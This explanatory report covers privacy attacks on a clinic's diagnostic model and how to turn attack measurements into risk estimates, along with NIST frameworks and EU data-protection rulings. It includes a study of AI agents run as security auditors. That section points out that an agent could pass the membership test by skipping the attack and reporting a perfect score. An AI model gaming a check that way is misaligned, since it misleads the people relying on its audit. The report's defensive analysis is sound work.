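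### Property inference and harm to groups

Property inference targets facts about a whole dataset. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) gives the example of the share of women in a smile-detection dataset. In a common form of the attack, the attacker trains shadow models on datasets with different shares of women, then trains a classifier to tell the models apart. The classifier then estimates the share in the target model's training data.

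Suppose the clinic mostly treats people from one small immigrant community, and an attacker learns that 12% of its patients have an alcohol problem. Employers might then avoid everybody from that community, including people who have never been to the clinic. Like Mary, those people are harmed by a finding about a group, and a membership test would not detect that harm.

Differential privacy for individual records doesn't hide what share of a clinic's patients have a given trait. Among 10,000 patients, changing that share from 12% to 10% means changing about 200 records. Applying the guarantee 200 times turns ε = 1 into ε = 200, which is too weak to be useful. To get ε = 1 for the whole group, the clinic would need ε = 0.005 per record, and that much noise would probably also hide useful medical patterns.

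Noise designed to hide a particular property can work better. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) reports an attack on statistics from datasets of 100 records. The attacker had to tell whether an income-related property applied to 45% or 55% of the people, and was right 75% of the time without a defence and close to 50% of the time with this noise. The clinic would have to decide in advance which properties to hide, and it couldn't hide one that the model needs for its diagnoses.

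Suri and Evans (2021) note in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* that such attacks are hard to distinguish from the purpose of machine learning, since a useful model has to capture facts about a population. They measure the leakage by how many records an attacker would have to draw from the training population to learn as much. If the clinic's model reveals as much about the share of patients with alcohol problems as 30 randomly chosen records would, the leak is equivalent to 30 records. That figure would stay almost the same if Alice withdrew her record.

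## Turning measurements into a risk estimate

A true positive rate doesn't tell the clinic how much to spend on preventing an attack. For that, the clinic needs an estimate of the harm an attack would do and how often one is likely to happen. The simplest way to combine the two is expected loss, the average loss per year:

expected loss = attempts per year × people targeted × chance of success for each × harm to each

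The attack tests measure only the chance that an attack succeeds. For evasion, this is the success rate at the budget the attacker is likely to have, and for membership inference it is the true positive rate (TPR).

Suppose an attacker runs the earlier membership attack, which correctly flags 200 of the clinic's 10,000 patients. Two invented figures complete the estimate: a 5% chance of such an attack in any year, and a harm of $5,000 to each exposed patient. The expected loss is then

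0.05 × 10,000 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $50,000 a year

The result falls to $5,000 if the yearly chance of attack is 0.5% and rises to $200,000 if it is 20%. The clinic can't easily narrow this range by looking at past years, because Bob's queries look like any other user's.

### Which input matters most

Because the formula is a product, the input with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values has the most influence. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

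| Input | Lowest value | Highest value | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack in a year | 0.5% | 20% | $5,000 to $200,000 |
| Share of patients exposed | 1.2% | 10% | $30,000 to $250,000 |
| Harm to each exposed patient | $500 | $50,000 | $5,000 to $500,000 |

The 1.2% is the lower end of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for a test that flags 20 of 1,000 members. The upper end is only 3.1%, and the clinic could remove this sampling error by testing all 10,000 patients. The 10% allows for a better attack, such as one that also gets the fivefold gain that Wang and colleagues achieved.

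With these ranges, the harm to each patient affects the expected loss most, and the share of patients exposed affects it least. The expected loss is $300 a year if all three inputs are at their lowest and $10 million if they are all at their highest. More precise attack tests would hardly narrow that range.

The tests are much more useful for comparing two versions of a model. If a new training recipe halves the number of exposed patients, it halves the expected loss, whatever the chance of attack and the harm per patient. Suppose the recipe costs $20,000 a year and would cut the number of exposed patients from 200 to 100, with a harm of $5,000 each. It saves more than it costs if the yearly chance of attack is above 4%. The clinic only has to judge whether the chance is above 4%, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

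Differential privacy can set an upper limit on the estimate. With ε = 1 per patient and a negligible δ, an attack with an FPR of 0.1% can correctly flag at most about 27 of the 10,000 patients on average. With the original figures for attack frequency and harm, the expected loss is then at most about $6,750 a year, even if somebody invents a better attack.

### Harm to people wrongly flagged

The attack also flags 90 people who were never patients. If employers turn them down too and each loses $5,000, the expected loss rises from $50,000 to $72,500 a year.

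The expected harm to people who are wrongly flagged depends on how many people the attacker checks. On a list of a million people that includes the same 10,000 patients, the attack would wrongly flag 990 people. The expected harm to them would be $247,500 a year, almost five times the harm to real patients. An unreliable attack can therefore do more damage than a reliable one if the attacker acts on its results.

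### What an average hides

In 95% of years this attack on the clinic causes no loss, and in the other 5% it costs patients $1 million, so the loss in any single year is never the $50,000 average.

Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year that a thief copies an unencrypted backup with all 10,000 records. At $5,000 per patient, that would cost $50 million, so the expected loss is again $50,000 a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one membership attack is about 40%, and the chance of the backup theft is about 1%. A clinic that could afford to compensate patients after a membership attack might go bankrupt after the backup theft. The clinic should therefore estimate the chance of losing more than $1 million or $10 million, as well as the average loss.

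The average harm per patient can mislead in the same way. An average of $5,000 could mean that 200 patients lose $5,000 each, or that one loses a career worth $1 million and the other 199 lose nothing.

### Risk matrices and scores

Many organisations avoid such estimates by using a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Suppose "unlikely" means a yearly chance of 1% to 10%, and "major" means a loss of $500,000 to $5 million. Two risks rated both "unlikely" and "major" could then have expected yearly losses of $5,000 and $500,000.

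A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A 9% chance of losing $4.5 million is "unlikely" and "major", while a 12% chance of losing $600,000 is "possible" and "major". The matrix ranks the second risk higher, although the first has an expected loss of $405,000 and the second has an expected loss of $72,000.

Some organisations number the categories from 1 to 5 and multiply the numbers. But these are ordinal scores, which only give an order. A likelihood of 4 isn't necessarily twice a likelihood of 2, so the product has no clear meaning.

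Matrices are useful when a clinic has 50 possible risks and almost no data, because it can sort them in an afternoon and decide which to measure first. An expected loss built on guesses can also look more precise than it is. A single figure of $50,000 would hide the fact that the clinic's estimate of the yearly chance of attack ranges from 0.5% to 20%. A matrix would not remove that uncertainty, since the range covers three likelihood categories.

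### What the technical frameworks leave open

NIST's taxonomy helps with the first step, describing the attack. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of a model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They intend this shared vocabulary to inform later standards and guides for assessing security. A clinic can use the taxonomy to describe Bob precisely, but has to estimate for itself how often people like Bob attack and how much harm they do. The March 2025 edition was still current in early December 2026.

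In 2025, NIST also published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees. NIST asks evaluators to consider ε together with the unit it protects, the correctness of the software and the security of the underlying data. Choosing an acceptable ε remains a matter of judgement.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, is broader. It divides the work into four functions:

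- Govern assigns responsibilities.
- Map identifies the context and the risks.
- Measure covers testing and evaluation.
- Manage decides what to do about the results.

The framework is voluntary and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk for all organisations, so two clinics could follow it, measure the same true positive rate and reach different decisions.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, is developing AIVSS, a numerical score for risks from AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions. OWASP presents the score as one data point for the Measure function, which can then inform a decision under Manage to keep, limit or discontinue a system. Version 0.8 was released in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security company Spektion still described the system as early-stage in mid-2026.

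According to Spektion, AIVSS starts with a catalogued software flaw's score under CVSS, the standard severity rating. It combines this with a score for what the agent can do, a multiplier for the threat and a factor for existing protections. AIVSS therefore suits an agent with a known software flaw better than it suits the clinic's diagnosis model, whose overfitting is unlikely to be listed in any catalogue of flaws. Somebody still has to judge what the score means for a particular organisation, because it isn't a yearly probability or an amount of money.

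### When a model counts as personal data

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which is a different test from a risk estimate. If Alice is identifiable from the trained model, the clinic has duties towards her for the model as well as for the database. Under Recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, deciding whether someone is identifiable means considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation or anyone else.

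The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, applied this test to trained models in December 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Some models clearly aren't, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. Other models need an assessment case by case, and two things must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

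1. the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about them directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
2. the likelihood that somebody could obtain such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident

Regulators should consider the training data, who can access the model, what other information an attacker might have, the cost and time required, and the available technology. A model that only employees can use may therefore need less testing than one released to the public.

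The requirement covers every person, so a low average TPR isn't enough if a few records are far more exposed. The EDPB gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant". The test doesn't depend on harm, so a model that reveals only trivial facts about people could still contain personal data, and a low expected loss wouldn't make it anonymous.

The opinion lists membership inference, attribute inference, extraction and reconstruction among the attacks that a regulator might expect an organisation to test for. It says that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. The table shows how some of the measurements discussed earlier could support a claim that the clinic's model is anonymous.

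| Measurement | What a good result would support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Membership TPR for each patient at a low FPR | Known attacks can't reliably single out any patient | A better attack may exist |
| Probability of extracting text over many attempts | Users are unlikely to obtain training text through queries | An exact-match test misses lightly edited copies |
| Attribute inference compared with imputation | The model adds little to what an outsider could guess | The result depends on what data the outsider has |
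| Proven ε per patient | Even unknown attacks have limited success | A large ε rules out little, and the code may be faulty |

None of these would settle the matter alone. The EDPB says that regulators should also look at documents covering, for example, the threat model, code reviews, the ratio of training data to parameters, and who tested the model, when and how. If a regulator can't confirm from these documents that the clinic took effective measures, it can conclude that the clinic has failed to meet its duty of accountability. A poor test result is more decisive than a good one, because a clinic whose own audit correctly flags 200 patients would struggle to argue that the likelihood is insignificant for all of them.

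### What has changed since 2024

The most important ruling since then concerned pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace direct identifiers such as names. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (September 2025) clarified when such data remain personal after an organisation passes them to another party. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that this depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. According to Mondaq's *The art of staying anonymous confirmed European court decides*, a recipient without the identifying information must assess whether the risk of identification is non-existent or insignificant.

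The case wasn't about a trained model, but the same reasoning could apply to one. The clinic's model might be personal data for the clinic, which holds the patient records, and for an insurer that knows many of the patients, but anonymous for a software company that receives only the model. A leakage test would then have to use the knowledge and access of the organisation being assessed.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July 2026, follow this approach and state that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. The final version will replace the 2014 opinion on anonymisation, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). In its opinion on AI models, the EDPB had told regulators to use that 2014 opinion. The public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside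 Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

The GDPR's definition of personal data has not changed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment under which data would not necessarily be personal just because somebody could use them to identify an individual. The member states' governments rejected that change in their negotiating position, announced on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the existing definition and that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position. In mid-November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned.

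### AI agents as auditors

Few clinics employ anyone who can run these tests, so researchers have tried giving the work to AI agents. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, from July 2026, gave agents a trained model, a patient dataset and written instructions. The agents had to code four tests, run them and combine the results into a security score from 0 to 100. They could issue up to 40 commands and had no human help.

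| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Resistance to small changes in the input | 35% |
| Resistance to membership inference | 25% |
| Match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes | 20% |
| Number of small steps needed to change a diagnosis | 20% |

The study used three models for diagnosing breast cancer and three for predicting deaths in intensive care. Three AI systems each audited every model three times, for a total of 54 runs. A run passed if its total score was within 5 points of a reference solution's and each part's score was within 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

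| AI system | Runs passed | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

In five of its failed runs, GPT-4o stopped before writing a results file. In another it left the file empty, and in the last it measured all four parts correctly but added them up wrong, reporting 34.84 instead of 56.84. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more than a year old when tested, so these failures are weak evidence about newer systems.

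The results are good evidence that agents can turn detailed instructions into working tests quickly and cheaply. Claude audited all six models in about 25 minutes. But the instructions outlined the code for each attack, so the agents didn't have to choose the attacks or decide which attackers were realistic. Claude's scores were identical across its three runs of each audit largely because it chose the same random seed every time, so they don't show how much the results would vary with other seeds.

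The study is much weaker evidence that agents can measure leakage. All six reference scores for membership resistance were between 0.965 and 1.000, so an agent that skipped the attack and always reported 1.000 would have passed this part in every run. The score also uses the attack's average accuracy, which was at most about 52% in the reference solution. An average that low could still hide a few patients whom an attack identifies with certainty.

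The scoring system, which the same researcher had developed earlier, has two further problems. First, good results in some parts can offset a failure in another. If a membership attack identified every patient correctly and the other three parts were perfect, the model would score 75 and receive "conditional" approval. Second, a high score can reflect a weak attack. Two models scored a perfect 1.0 for resistance to small input changes, but according to the study, the attack may have failed to find effective changes for that type of model.

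An agent can therefore do much of the programming for the clinic. Someone still has to choose which attacker to model, check that the attack works on a model known to leak, and decide whether the result is acceptable.

### What a risk report should state

A reader can use a risk estimate only if the report specifies what the estimate applies to. The table shows the minimum information the clinic should report, with invented test details. The clinic set the attack's threshold on separate records and then ran the test on 1,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

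| Item | What the clinic's report might state |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An employer with the health details of 100,000 people, 10,000 of them patients. The employer can query the model and train shadow models on similar data, but can't see the parameters. |
| Data | 10,000 patients, with all of a patient's records counted together. Results for small groups and for the most exposed patients appear separately. |
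| Stage | The version now online, after fine-tuning and the latest deletions. The test doesn't cover the base model's training data or the backups. |
| Measure | A TPR of 2% at an FPR of 0.1%, which means about 200 patients correctly flagged and 90 other people wrongly flagged. The expected loss is $72,500 a year if each of them loses $5,000. |
| Uncertainty | The 95% intervals are 1.2% to 3.1% for the TPR and 0.05% to 0.18% for the FPR. A better attack could expose more patients. The yearly chance of attack, between 0.5% and 20%, and the harm per person are judgements. |
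| Date | Tested on 1 December 2026. The clinic will repeat the test after any update or deletion, and when researchers publish a stronger attack. |
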